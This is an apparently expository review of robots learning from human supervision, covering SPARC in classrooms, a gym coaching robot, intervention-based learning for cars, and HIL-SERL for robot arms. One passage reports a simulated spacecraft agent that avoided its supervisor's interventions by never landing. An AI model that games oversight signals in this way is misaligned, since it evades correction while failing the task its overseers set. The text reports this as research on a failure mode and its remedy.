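In the companion-teaching experiments, programs played both the teacher and the callers. SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) gives the supervisor similar powers, and its developers have tested it with people in both roles. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) used it in two primary schools in Plymouth, England, to train a robot that helps children with a learning game, as described in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*.

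The game teaches food webs. Ten animals appear on a large touchscreen between the child and a small humanoid robot. Each animal loses energy over time, and the child keeps it alive by moving it to something it eats. A round ends when three animals run out of energy. The robot can congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an animal, or move an animal towards its food as a hint. The supervisor sits in the same room, out of the child's sight, with a tablet that shows the game and has buttons for the robot's actions.

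A robot that works with children can't learn by ordinary trial and error. It has to behave acceptably from the first session and learn from few examples, because each one takes up a child's time. Simulators don't reproduce children's behaviour well enough to replace sessions with real children. The robot's teacher is also unlikely to be an engineer, so the teaching has to fit into their normal work.

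### Silence as consent

SPARC works as follows:

1. The robot starts with no policy. The supervisor picks every action on the tablet, and the robot carries it out.
2. The robot stores each choice together with the state of the game. It soon starts to propose actions of its own, which appear on the tablet.
3. The supervisor can confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose a different action.
4. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay.
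5. The robot stores her response and uses it in later proposals.

The robot carries out a proposed action unless the supervisor vetoes it. Senft and colleagues compare this to predictive text on a phone, although ignoring a suggested word usually means rejecting it.

With this rule, the supervisor no longer has to confirm good proposals, but she must cancel bad ones that she could otherwise have ignored. The rule therefore reduces her work only once the good proposals outnumber those she wants to ignore. It may add work at the start, when the robot knows little. It also creates a risk for the child, because the robot will carry out whatever it has proposed if the supervisor looks away for a few seconds.

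### Two experiments before the classroom

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2015), in *SPARC*, first tested the method with ten members of a robotics research group. Each supervised a robot that helped a second robot sort pictures into happy and sad. The second robot played a child, using a simple model of engagement and motivation. The supervised robot could prompt the child, praise it, give supportive feedback after a mistake, or wait. It proposed one of these actions two seconds after each of the child's moves, or after five quiet seconds, and the supervisor had three seconds to choose another.

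Each person spent ten minutes with a robot that learned from their choices and ten minutes with one that proposed actions at random. People who started with the learning robot overrode 31% of its actions, and then 68% of the random robot's. People who started with the random robot overrode 50% of its actions, and then 46% of the learning robot's, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups rated the work as lighter with the learning robot, and the child-robot did about equally well with either. Senft and colleagues expected the method to reduce how often supervisors had to intervene, but not how much attention they had to pay.

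A larger experiment compared this kind of veto with critique. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) asked 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The task had six steps, from putting a bowl on the table to putting the tray in the oven, and a wrong move such as putting the spoon in the oven ended the attempt. Each person used SPARC for three sessions and *interactive reinforcement learning* for three. With SPARC, the robot looked at the object it was about to use and waited two seconds for a correction. With interactive reinforcement learning, the teacher rewarded or punished an action after the robot had done it, and could click on an object to suggest that the robot use it next.

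SPARC did better than interactive reinforcement learning on nearly every measure. Only 12.5% of participants successfully trained the robot with interactive reinforcement learning. With SPARC, more than half taught the whole task in their final session without a single failure. The median first session lasted 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with the other method. Among people new to the task, the average workload score on a standard questionnaire was 9.0 for SPARC and 12.9 for the other method. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC, and half of all participants explained their preference in terms of control.

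One of the researchers also taught the robot five times with each method, using the best possible strategy. Both methods worked every time, but even this expert averaged 3.2 failures per session with the critique method and none with SPARC.

The comparison probably overstates SPARC's advantage. The researchers had to rebuild the rival method from a published description that left out some details. In the original study of that method, only 1 of 13 participants failed to teach the task, though those participants knew more about machine learning.

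The kitchen experiment also showed a drawback of treating the teacher's silence as consent. The robot gave itself a reward of 0.5 for an action the teacher had commanded and 0.25 for one the teacher had let pass. It therefore rewarded itself for mistakes the teacher missed through inattention, and the teacher had to correct what it had learned later. In some sessions the robot got stuck in a loop, such as moving left and then right, until the teacher stepped in. Senft and colleagues conclude that the teacher has to stay attentive at all times.

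### How the classroom robot learns

The classroom robot needed a more flexible learner because a child's game has no fixed sequence of correct steps. The robot describes each situation with 210 numbers between 0 and 1, including the animals' energy levels, the distances between items on the screen, and how long ago the child last touched something. It can choose among 655 actions. There are so many because moving one animal towards another counts as a separate action for each pair.

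The learner stores examples and looks for the one most like the present situation, a method called *nearest neighbour*. But each situation is described by 210 numbers, so two situations rarely look alike overall, even when they match in the few respects that matter. The supervisor can therefore mark on the tablet which features of the game led to her choice. If she moves the mouse towards the wheat because the mouse is hungry, she marks the mouse, and the learner ignores the features unrelated to it. Each stored example consists of an action, the values of the relevant features, and a reward of 1 if the supervisor chose or confirmed the action or −1 if she refused it.

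Twice a second, the learner finds the most similar stored example for each action and multiplies its similarity by its reward. It proposes the action with the highest result if that result is above a threshold, which the learner adjusts as examples accumulate. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, who adapted this learner for a running coach, give the similarity between a present situation x′ and a stored one x, over n features, as

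similarity = 1 − (1/n) × Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Suppose the supervisor once moved the mouse towards the wheat when the mouse's energy was 0.3 and its distance from the wheat was 0.8. Now the values are 0.4 and 0.6. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.04, and their average is 0.025, so the similarity is 1 − 0.025 = 0.975. Since she chose the action herself, its expected reward is 0.975. If the closest example of "congratulate" has a similarity of 0.99 but she refused it, the expected reward for "congratulate" is −0.99, and the robot will not propose it.

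Several of the features represent timing. Their values decay steadily after an event, such as the child touching an animal, so they differ between two seconds and ten seconds after feeding.

The robot therefore learns from its supervisor and doesn't merely obey her. Its stored examples serve the same purpose as a neural network's parameters, and each new example can change what the robot proposes next. Its reward comes entirely from the supervisor's responses, not from how long the animals live or what the child learns, so its goal is to do what she would approve of.

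### One minute with the 23rd child

Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 children in the supervised group. The robot made eight proposals.

| Time | What was happening | Robot's proposal | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 s | The frog had eaten the fly | Congratulate | Chose "wait", then congratulated the child herself 1.5 seconds later |
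| 14.6 s | The fly had just eaten an apple | Encourage | Confirmed |
| 20.6 s | The snake had eaten some of the bird | Congratulate | Moved the dragonfly close to the fly instead |
| 30.7 s | The child kept offering the dragonfly an apple | Encourage | Chose "wait" |
| 34.7 s | The child had picked up the wolf | Remind of the rules | Chose "wait" |
| 38.3 s | The child had picked up the grasshopper | Congratulate | Moved the mouse close to the wheat instead |
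| 51.4 s | The mouse had eaten the wheat | Congratulate | Confirmed |
| 54.4 s | The mouse was eating more wheat | Congratulate | Chose "wait" |

After the first of the supervisor's two hints, the child kept trying to feed the dragonfly apples. After the second, the child tried the wheat on a butterfly and then on the mouse, which ate it. One of the robot's rejected proposals was also badly timed, offering congratulations at 20.6 seconds, less than three seconds before the bird died.

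The supervisor answered every proposal in this minute, so the robot never took her silence as consent. She pressed a button nine times: four times to choose "wait", twice to confirm, twice to substitute another action and once to congratulate the child unprompted. If the robot had treated silence as refusal, she would have needed only five presses. One minute can't represent the whole study, but this one comes from near the end of training, when treating silence as consent should have been saving her the most work.

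### What the robot copied

The study had 75 children aged 8 to 10, in three groups of 25. In the passive group, the robot gave instructions at the start but no help during the game. In the supervised group, it learned from the supervisor. In the autonomous group, it used the policy it had learned, and a program accepted each of its proposals after a short delay. Each child played four rounds and took a test before, between and after them.

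One supervisor taught the robot throughout, so the children saw a consistent style, but the study didn't test what happens when supervisors differ. She was a psychology PhD student, not a schoolteacher. She knew little about machine learning and didn't know what the researchers expected to find, although she later became one of the paper's authors. She first practised with two children, and the researchers then erased what the robot had learned. After that, she taught it while 25 children played for about eight minutes each, a little over three hours in total.

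The autonomous robot used the same kinds of action as the supervised one. For example, it almost never moved an animal away from the wrong food, because the supervisor almost never did. But it used most kinds of action at different rates. Senft and colleagues compared the robots using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour a difference over no difference, and treated values above 3 as strong evidence of a difference. The values for congratulations, encouragement, reminders of the rules and moving animals towards food ranged from 22 to about 51,000. The researchers think the learner drew on some stored examples much more often than others.

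The timing matched better. The researchers measured how long after the last feeding each kind of action came. For all five common kinds, the Bayes factor was at most 0.21. This test is limited because it tracks only one event, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out many of the ways actions depend on the state of the game.

The children's play and test results were as follows. Learning gain is the share of what a child didn't know at the first test that he or she had learned by the last.

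| | Passive robot | Supervised robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different correct feedings, round 1 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Different correct feedings, round 4 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Minutes played, round 1 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Minutes played, round 4 | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.81 |
| Learning gain | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Children with either active robot found more of the 25 correct links between animals and food than those with the passive robot, with little difference between the two active robots. Children with the supervised robot also kept their animals alive longer than those with the passive one. For the autonomous robot, this difference fell just short of the researchers' threshold.

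The children's learning gains did not differ between groups (Bayes factor 0.15). All three groups learned a little, including the one whose robot gave no help. The supervisor hadn't improved on that robot's results either, so poor copying doesn't explain why the autonomous robot didn't. The study therefore shows that a person can teach a robot a way of tutoring in a few hours, but not that this way of tutoring teaches children more about food webs.

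Senft and colleagues also didn't compare the learned policy with a random one or one designed by an engineer, and they acknowledge that such a policy might have done as well. A robot that offered encouragement at random moments might also have led children to try more feedings.

### The workload that stayed the same

Senft and colleagues predicted that the supervisor's work would shrink as the robot learned: she would accept more proposals, reject fewer and choose fewer actions herself. Instead, all three counts stayed roughly level across the 25 children. A straight-line trend explained only 2% of the variation in accepted proposals, 9% in rejected ones and 0.1% in the actions she chose herself.

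The supervisor's own account was different. She kept a diary during the study, and in an interview afterwards she said that her workload had fallen. Senft and colleagues divide her diary into three phases:

- **Sessions 1 to 3.** She concentrated on making the robot behave well and paid little attention to its proposals. In the third session she was dismissing more of them than she wanted to.
- **Sessions 4 to 11.** She looked at the proposals more but gave them little credit. She found the robot "a bit overwhelming", and she turned down many of its ideas to slow the game.
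- **Sessions 12 to 25.** She let the robot do more of what it proposed, and noticed that she had been skipping good proposals automatically. She never trusted it completely.

By then she could type her notes on a laptop at the start of a session while keeping an eye on the tablet. Yet after many sessions she wrote, "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions", even when they were valid.

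Senft and colleagues' main explanation is that the robot proposed actions too often. The supervisor was overloaded and sometimes had no time to judge a proposal properly. Because silence counted as consent, she then had to cancel the proposal or let the child receive an unchecked action. Cancelling for lack of time would keep the number of rejections high even if the proposals were improving. It may also have damaged the training data, because the robot stored a refusal as evidence against the action even when the proposal had been reasonable.

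Her teaching method may be another reason. According to *LEADOR* (2021), a later account of this project and the running coach, the supervisor noticed that the robot rarely started certain actions, so she used them more often towards the end of training to teach them to the robot. Some of the actions she chose herself in the late sessions were therefore lessons, but they look like failures if the robot's progress is measured by how much less she does.

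The counts and the diary measure different things. A button press that took real thought in session 2 may have been a habit by session 20, so the supervisor's effort could fall while the count stayed the same. The log also leaves out the work she did when she read a proposal and let it pass. The diary can't show how much the robot's learning eased her work, because she was also getting used to the tablet and the game, and it might have felt easier even with a robot that learned nothing. A second group of supervisors with a non-learning robot, as in the 2015 experiment, would have separated the effect of the robot's learning from the effect of practice. With only one supervisor, the study also can't show whether her caution was typical.

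The difference between the laboratory and the classroom may also come from when each robot could propose an action and whether it could choose to wait. The 2015 robot proposed actions only at set moments, and "wait" was one of the four actions it could learn. The classroom robot checked for something to propose twice a second, and none of its 655 actions was to wait. This explanation is inferred from the two designs, but the next study found the same fault.

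### A running coach in a gym

Winkle and colleagues used the method for much longer, in an 11-week study with users who came back week after week. A fitness instructor trained a humanoid robot to coach people through Couch to 5km, a British public-health programme that builds up from short runs to 30 minutes of running. The robot stood by a treadmill in a university gym and told each runner when to run or walk. It could also praise, challenge, sympathise, joke, or tell the runner to speed up or slow down. Nine of the ten participants finished the study.

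The instructor had spent 12.5 hours with the researchers designing the robot's actions and inputs. During training he used a tablet to confirm, refuse or start actions, as in the classroom, and proposals he ignored went ahead. The robot's inputs included heart rate, treadmill speed, progress through the programme and the runner's personality scores. The instructor also got to know the runners and wrote himself notes, such as a reminder to challenge one of them further.

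Winkle and colleagues changed how the robot learned from silence. A proposal earned a reward of 1 if the instructor confirmed it, −1 if he refused it and 0 if he let it pass. The runner still heard a proposal that the instructor let pass, but the robot no longer took his silence as proof that the action was right. The learner multiplies similarity by reward, so an example with a reward of 0 gives the action no support in similar situations. This reduces the risk that the robot learns a mistake because the instructor wasn't paying attention, but the robot also learns very little from an instructor who approves good proposals by staying silent.

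Unlike the classroom study, this study compared the learning robot with a robot that followed rules. The researchers and the instructor wrote the rules, and the runners alternated between the two robots in the early weeks. The instructor couldn't write rules for some actions. He saw no general condition for telling a joke, for example, and he considered "speed up" unsafe if the robot used it at the wrong time. With the learning robot, he could choose these actions case by case.

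In the last phase the learning robot ran 28 sessions without any intervention, and its mix of actions was close to that under supervision. It behaved significantly differently with two runners who the instructor thought needed different approaches, while the rule-based robot treated them almost identically. Several runners said the learning robot's comments had become more accurate or better suited to them. Winkle and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not report whether the runners exercised more or ran better with one robot than the other.

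The instructor's robot learned what to do and for whom, but not when to act or that doing nothing is sometimes right. It made a proposal every time the learner received new data. The researchers had already limited proposals to one every 10 seconds to avoid swamping the instructor's tablet, and for the autonomous sessions they raised the interval to 30 seconds to match the rule-based robot. Part of the robot's restraint therefore came from this timer. The classroom robot did copy its supervisor's timing relative to feedings, but it too made more proposals than she wanted.

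In principle, the expert switches the robot to autonomous mode once its proposals seem good enough to trust, but in the gym study, the schedule determined when this happened. Therapists could also train robots this way. *Introducing CARESSER* (Andriella, Torras and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for robots that assist with cognitive therapy and learn on site from therapists' knowledge and demonstrations.

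The gym study doesn't show how much attention such teaching requires. The instructor attended the sessions throughout, and Winkle and colleagues left a detailed analysis of his exchanges with the learner for later work.

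## Inferring the goal from when a driving supervisor takes over

The classroom robot treated its supervisor's silence as consent to one proposal at a time. When a person supervises a self-driving car, silence covers much more, because every moment they leave the wheel alone suggests that the driving was acceptable. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduces Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method based on this idea. The supervisor watches a small car, takes over when it goes wrong, steers it back to safety and returns control. The car gets no reward for staying on course, so it has to infer from the takeovers what counts as good enough. This makes EIL a form of goal refinement.

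### What a takeover implies

EIL assumes that some combinations of situation and action are good enough. While the car stays among them, the supervisor does nothing, even if he or she would have steered differently. As soon as the car leaves them, the supervisor takes over and brings it back. An agent that only has to be good enough needs to learn only the boundary of this set, which takes much less guidance than learning to act optimally everywhere, because that requires an expert's label everywhere.

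HG-DAgger, the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues, ignores the driving that led to a takeover. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how this can fail. At a junction, only the left turn leads to trouble. The car turns left, and the supervisor takes over and demonstrates the way out. An agent trained only on that demonstration can learn the way out perfectly and still turn left every time, because nothing in its data marks the turn as a mistake.

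### From takeovers to a loss

The car gives each action *a* in each situation *s* a score, Q(s, a), and picks the action with the lowest score. The score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold B. Unlike a standard Q-value, it is worse when higher and doesn't predict future reward. The supervisor's behavior puts three kinds of constraint on the scores, and training reduces a *loss* that measures how badly the current scores violate each one.

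| What the supervisor does | What the scores should satisfy | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the car continue | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Takes over soon after the car's action | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Steers with action a | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The total loss adds the first two rows, which come from the timing of the takeover, to λ times the third, which comes from the steering. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and λ to 1. After each round of driving, they retrain the car on all the data collected so far, as in DAgger.

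Suppose a car drives down a corridor and can steer left, straight or right. It controls the first three steps and drifts towards the right-hand wall. The supervisor takes over for the last two steps. For simplicity, only the step just before the takeover counts as bad.

| Step | Score for left | Score for straight | Score for right | Who steers, and how | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
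| 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Car, straight | Good enough | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Car, straight | Good enough | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | Car, right | Bad | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | Supervisor, left | Correction | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Supervisor, straight | Correction | 0 |

The total is 1.6, with 0.7 from the timing and 0.9 from the steering. HG-DAgger would train only on the last two steps. EIL also raises the score for steering right at step 3 to at least 0. If the other scores at that step stay the same, the car will go straight there next time, even though the supervisor showed only that its choice was wrong, not what to do instead. It may then never get close enough to the wall to need the correction.

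If every action scores exactly 0, all three losses are 0 even though the car has learned nothing. Adding a small margin around the threshold is a common way to prevent this, but the published losses don't include one.

In the driving experiments, the score is a weighted sum of features such as how sharply a manoeuvre turns, how far it stays from obstacles and whether it crosses the track boundary. The car learns from the supervisor's guidance by updating the weights. If the supervisor keeps taking over near walls, the penalty for being close to walls increases, which changes what the car tries to avoid.

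Spencer and colleagues also prove that the best policy from N rounds has an expected loss of at most ε + γ. Here ε is the average loss of the best single set of weights, chosen with hindsight, and γ measures how much worse the car's successive policies did than that set. The bound holds because the best policy can't be worse than the average of the policies, and their average loss is at most ε + γ. With this training rule, γ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof requires a score of a simple mathematical form, such as the weighted sum used here, and it covers the loss in the table, not the number of crashes.

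### One minute of control on a real car

The car was a one-tenth-scale model with a laser scanner and a camera. At every step it compared 64 short manoeuvres, each about three metres long, and carried out the first movement of the best one. EIL counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead and a bad position usually starts with a plan made that far back. The researchers trained EIL separately on a straight corridor and a sharp right turn, starting from very poor weights and one full demonstration.

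In simulation, a program with hand-tuned weights acted as the supervisor. EIL made better choices than behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger for the same amount of driving, and for the same amount of expert control. The supervisor program used the same features and kind of score as the car, so the car could in principle match it exactly. The car's features may not fully capture a human supervisor's standards.

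A person supervised the real car's right turn for up to 24 rounds of 70 steps. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how the car drove after all 24 rounds.

| Method | Steps under the supervisor's control | All steps | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
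| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

The 311 steps are the "about one minute" of expert control that Spencer and colleagues report. At that rate, the 1,120 steps are about three and a half minutes, and the supervisor had to watch throughout. The result is still impressive for a car that began with very poor weights, but it covers only one corner and one way of supervising.

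Spencer and colleagues say that the real-car results confirmed their simulations, but HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer steps of both kinds. EIL's advantage on the real car was smoother driving. HG-DAgger trained mostly on sharp recoveries, so its car weaved along the track, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor had left alone. Neither car stayed as far from obstacles as the human driver did, which is consistent with a method that stops improving once the supervisor has no reason to step in.

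As with other human-gated methods, guidance has no set end. The researchers choose the best policy from all the rounds by testing them.

### Late, cautious and inattentive supervisors

The inference works only if the supervisor takes over just when the car's driving stops being good enough. Spencer and colleagues varied the simulated supervisor's strictness and found that a middle setting worked best. A strict supervisor did more of the driving and took over so early that the car rarely reached the varied situations it needed to learn from. At the extreme, the supervisor drives all the time and EIL becomes behavioural cloning. A lenient supervisor almost never took over, so the car got little criticism and few corrections. When a person takes over out of caution, EIL marks the preceding steps as bad, although they may have been fine.

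Inconsistent supervision did more lasting harm. In a racing game, the researchers used a trained neural network as the supervisor, and it often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Disagreement between supervisors would probably cause a similar problem. If one supervisor lets an action pass and another takes over after the same action in the same place, one label pushes the action's score down to the threshold and the other pushes it up. The score settles at the threshold, and the car learns nothing about that action. Spencer and colleagues left learning from several supervisors to future work.

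Delay in taking over is a separate problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) examines it with people supervising simulated cars. Some takeovers came late because the supervisor had not reacted in time, others because the supervisor was waiting to see whether the car would recover. The researchers also asked supervisors to become more tolerant as the car improved, to imitate growing trust.

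On a crowded four-lane highway, the car trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every test and covered 130 units of distance, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. EIL had learned to treat risky driving as acceptable because supervisors had let it continue. Neither a short nor a long window before the takeover solved this, since a long window also contains harmless steps. But at a roundabout and a junction, EIL's car crashed or left the road slightly less often than HG-DAgger's.

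Zhu and colleagues' own method asks the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that the supervisor could no longer prevent. The supervisor can answer after the drive. The method then compares pairs of driving segments. If a supervisor who tolerated errors up to level 3 took over, that segment must have been worse than one that a supervisor at level 1 let pass. But if the strict supervisor took over and the lenient one did not, the segments can't be ranked, because the lenient supervisor might have let both pass. The method learns a cost function from the valid comparisons and trains the car to avoid high-cost actions, including in situations where no one corrected it. On the highway, 34% of its drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The figure rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' own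 ratings with the tolerance level they had asked the supervisors to apply.

These methods still assume a rule for when people step in, but how people actually time their takeovers is an empirical question. *MILE* (2025) instead models how takeovers occur, including why an expert chooses not to step in.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

EIL requires choosing in advance how many steps to blame for a takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to assign the blame instead. The step that leads to a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action's value is −1 just before the takeover, −0.9 one step earlier and about −0.35 ten steps earlier, if the car always drives the same way after that action. The blame therefore shrinks gradually for earlier steps, without a fixed cut-off.

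RLIF also doesn't need the supervisor to be good at the task. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas RLIF would teach it to avoid getting so close to a collision. In a simulated hopping task, the supervisor scored about 15 on a scale where 100 is expert level. The agent trained with RLIF scored 108, and the one trained with HG-DAgger scored 25.

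The supervisors in these simulations were programs that did the task poorly, but a separate, better evaluator decided when they should take over. Performance dropped when Luo and colleagues made the evaluator worse. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the average score fell from 78 to 35 when takeovers came at random. RLIF also worked with a human supervisor on a real robot arm, which learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in every test after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. HIL-SERL, a later system for robot arms, instead rewards the arm for completing the task.

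An agent can also avoid takeovers without doing its job. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The supervisor intervenes only when the craft descends too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Only the best policy avoids intervention if the supervisor steps in after every departure from the best action, but many useless policies do too if the supervisor only prevents disasters. EIL's guarantee for supervisors who only press an emergency stop has the same weakness, because it limits the number of stops but doesn't ensure that the car will arrive. In the full EIL method, the corrections and the initial demonstration supply some of the missing information.

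Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that has already learned something about the task, such as one trained by behavioural cloning. The agent receives −1 for each intervention and a small penalty for departing from the starting policy's choices. The interventions rule out bad behaviour, and the penalty favours what the starting policy would do among the behaviours that remain. With the same supervisor, the agent learned to land the spacecraft. RIFT also handled late interventions that made RLIF worse. But its benefit depends on the starting policy. With one that had learned only to avoid interventions, RIFT barely changed its success rate of nearly 50%. All the supervisors in this study were programs.

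### Giving the agent subgoals

A supervisor can also state part of the goal directly. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), people marked situations the agent must pass through to finish the task. For a car backing into a narrow space, one of these is the position from which it has to turn.

1. The agent gets one or two complete demonstrations and the list of subgoals, which divide the task into parts.
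2. It tries each part in order. If the shortest route takes 10 steps and the allowance is 5, it fails when it hasn't arrived after 15.
3. It gets a new demonstration, but only of the part it failed.
4. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward that fits the demonstrations and differs from its own failed attempts, and then tries again.

Inverse reinforcement learning tends to give a higher reward to situations that appear often in demonstrations. Extra demonstrations around a difficult subgoal therefore raise the reward there, so the supervisor's advice changes the agent's goal as well as its route.

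Pan and colleagues tested this on grid mazes and a parking task with about 5,000 possible positions. The agent needed fewer demonstrated steps than one that received complete demonstrations whenever it failed. Random subgoals worked in the smallest maze but not in the next size up, so the choice of subgoals mattered. People chose the subgoals, but a shortest-path program produced the demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how much effort the method would save a human teacher. The method also suits only tasks in which every good route passes through the same few places. EIL can work without such places because the supervisor never has to describe the task.

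### Turning takeovers into preferences

Recent work gets more information from each takeover by treating it as a comparison between two actions. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that shows the supervisor a forecast of the car's path, so that they can step in before the danger arrives. If the car proposes to steer right and the supervisor steers left, the method records a preference for left over right, both in the present situation and in the next several situations that the forecast predicts would have come next. EIL instead applies a takeover to the steps before it.

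The car never reached those forecast situations, so the preferences there are guesses. Steering left may be correct at first but wrong ten steps later. Cai and colleagues prove that forecasting too few steps leaves out dangerous situations, while forecasting too many fills the data with wrong preferences. In tests on simulated driving and robot tasks, with both programs and people as supervisors, their method learned faster than an earlier takeover method. It adjusts the policy directly without building a separate score or reward, so no one can inspect the goal it has inferred.

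In an ordinary car, the supervisor is also the user, and a takeover may reflect the driver's preferences rather than a safety concern. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) studied this with 43 drivers in a moving simulator in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. The existing driver-assistance function sets the car's speed from map data and follows the driver's pedal inputs, but does not retain any corrections. The new version stores a speed profile for the route and adjusts it after each drive.

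The adjustment allows for human reactions much as EIL does. If a driver presses the accelerator between the 100-metre and 140-metre marks, the function extends the change back to the 80-metre mark, because the driver probably wanted it sooner. It then averages the driver's speed and its own, because people tend to overcorrect. If the driver reached 80 km/h where the function would have driven at 70, the new target is 75 km/h before smoothing.

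The share of driving time with an intervention fell from 54.7% to 23.0%, partly because the counting rule changed. With the old version, time at a speed the driver had set by hand counted as intervention, but with the new version only newly set speeds counted. The share of time on the pedals, which doesn't have this problem, fell from 22.3% to 12.0%. Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, but every driver tried the old version first, so practice may have helped.

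The new version learned from every intervention, including accidental ones, and drivers found it irritating to undo what it had wrongly learned. It could also drive above the displayed speed because of something the driver had done there earlier. Many drivers wanted an explanation on the dashboard when this happened. Several preferred the new version's speeds but rated the old version higher overall, mainly because the new one lacked these explanations.

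## Correcting a robot arm while it practises

In most of the driving studies, the car had to learn from takeovers both how to drive and what counted as good driving. The goal is easier to specify for a robot arm on a workbench, because a camera can show whether the part is in its slot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which uses such a check as the arm's reward, so the person who takes over only has to show the arm how to reach the goal. The researchers used it to teach arms to push a memory card into a motherboard, assemble a small shelf and fit a belt over two pulleys. These experiments have no separate user. The supervisor, whom the researchers call the operator, watches the arm while it practises.

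### How HIL-SERL trains an arm

Each new task starts from scratch and goes through the same steps:

1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes.
2. A classifier trains on these examples until it is usually right more than 95% of the time. From then on it gives the arm a positive reward when the task is finished and nothing otherwise.
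3. The operator demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times. The system stores these recordings in a *demonstration buffer*.
4. The arm practises. Ten times a second, its policy chooses a small movement from the camera images and from the position, speed and forces at its hand. An attempt usually lasts ten seconds at most. The operator can take control at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm's hand in whichever direction the operator pushes or twists it.
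5. Meanwhile, a separate program keeps updating the Q-values and the policy and regularly sends the new policy to the arm. It takes half of each batch of training data from the demonstration buffer and half from a *practice buffer*.

The program stores the arm's own movements only in the practice buffer, but stores the operator's corrections in both the practice and demonstration buffers. Each buffer supplies half of every batch, so the program trains on each corrected step much more often, even when a few minutes of correction are mixed with an hour of the arm's own attempts. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the practice buffer 30,000, the program draws each demonstrated step ten times as often as each practice step, and each corrected step 11 times as often because it is in both buffers.

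For tasks that involve contact, the arm has a low-level controller as well as the operator's supervision. The controller limits how hard the arm can push, so the arm can try random movements without breaking a memory card.

### Why the arm can overtake its operator

HG-DAgger trains a policy to reproduce the operator's corrections, so the operator's skill limits the result. HIL-SERL uses the same corrections as evidence of what happens after an action. For every stored step, whoever controlled the arm, training moves Q(s, a) towards

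r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the arm's policy would choose there, and γ is the discount factor. The policy then learns to choose actions with high Q-values. If the arm finds a better movement than the operator's, the training rule does not push it back towards the operator's movement.

The discount also favours speed. For the memory card, γ was 0.97 per step. If success is worth 1 point, then at the start of the attempt it is worth about 0.08 if it comes after 8.3 seconds (83 steps), the HG-DAgger policy's average time on that task, and about 0.23 if it comes after 4.8 seconds, the HIL-SERL policy's average. When an operator uses a knob to move the arm slowly and carefully, a policy that copies the operator learns to be slow too, whereas HIL-SERL's training rewards finishing sooner.

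Practice also taught the arms to recover. When someone forced the gripper open in the middle of a task, the arm picked the part up again and carried on. When two arms got a dashboard panel stuck, they lifted it off and tried again. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the arm's own exploration, because a policy that only imitates cannot learn from the results of its actions.

The corrections update the arm's parameters but do not change its aim, so they are not goal refinement. The operator sets the aim earlier, by choosing the examples that train the classifier.

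### Short corrections and long rescues

Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the arm explore. They warn against repeated long interventions that end in success, especially early on, because the arm then overestimates its Q-values and training can become unstable.

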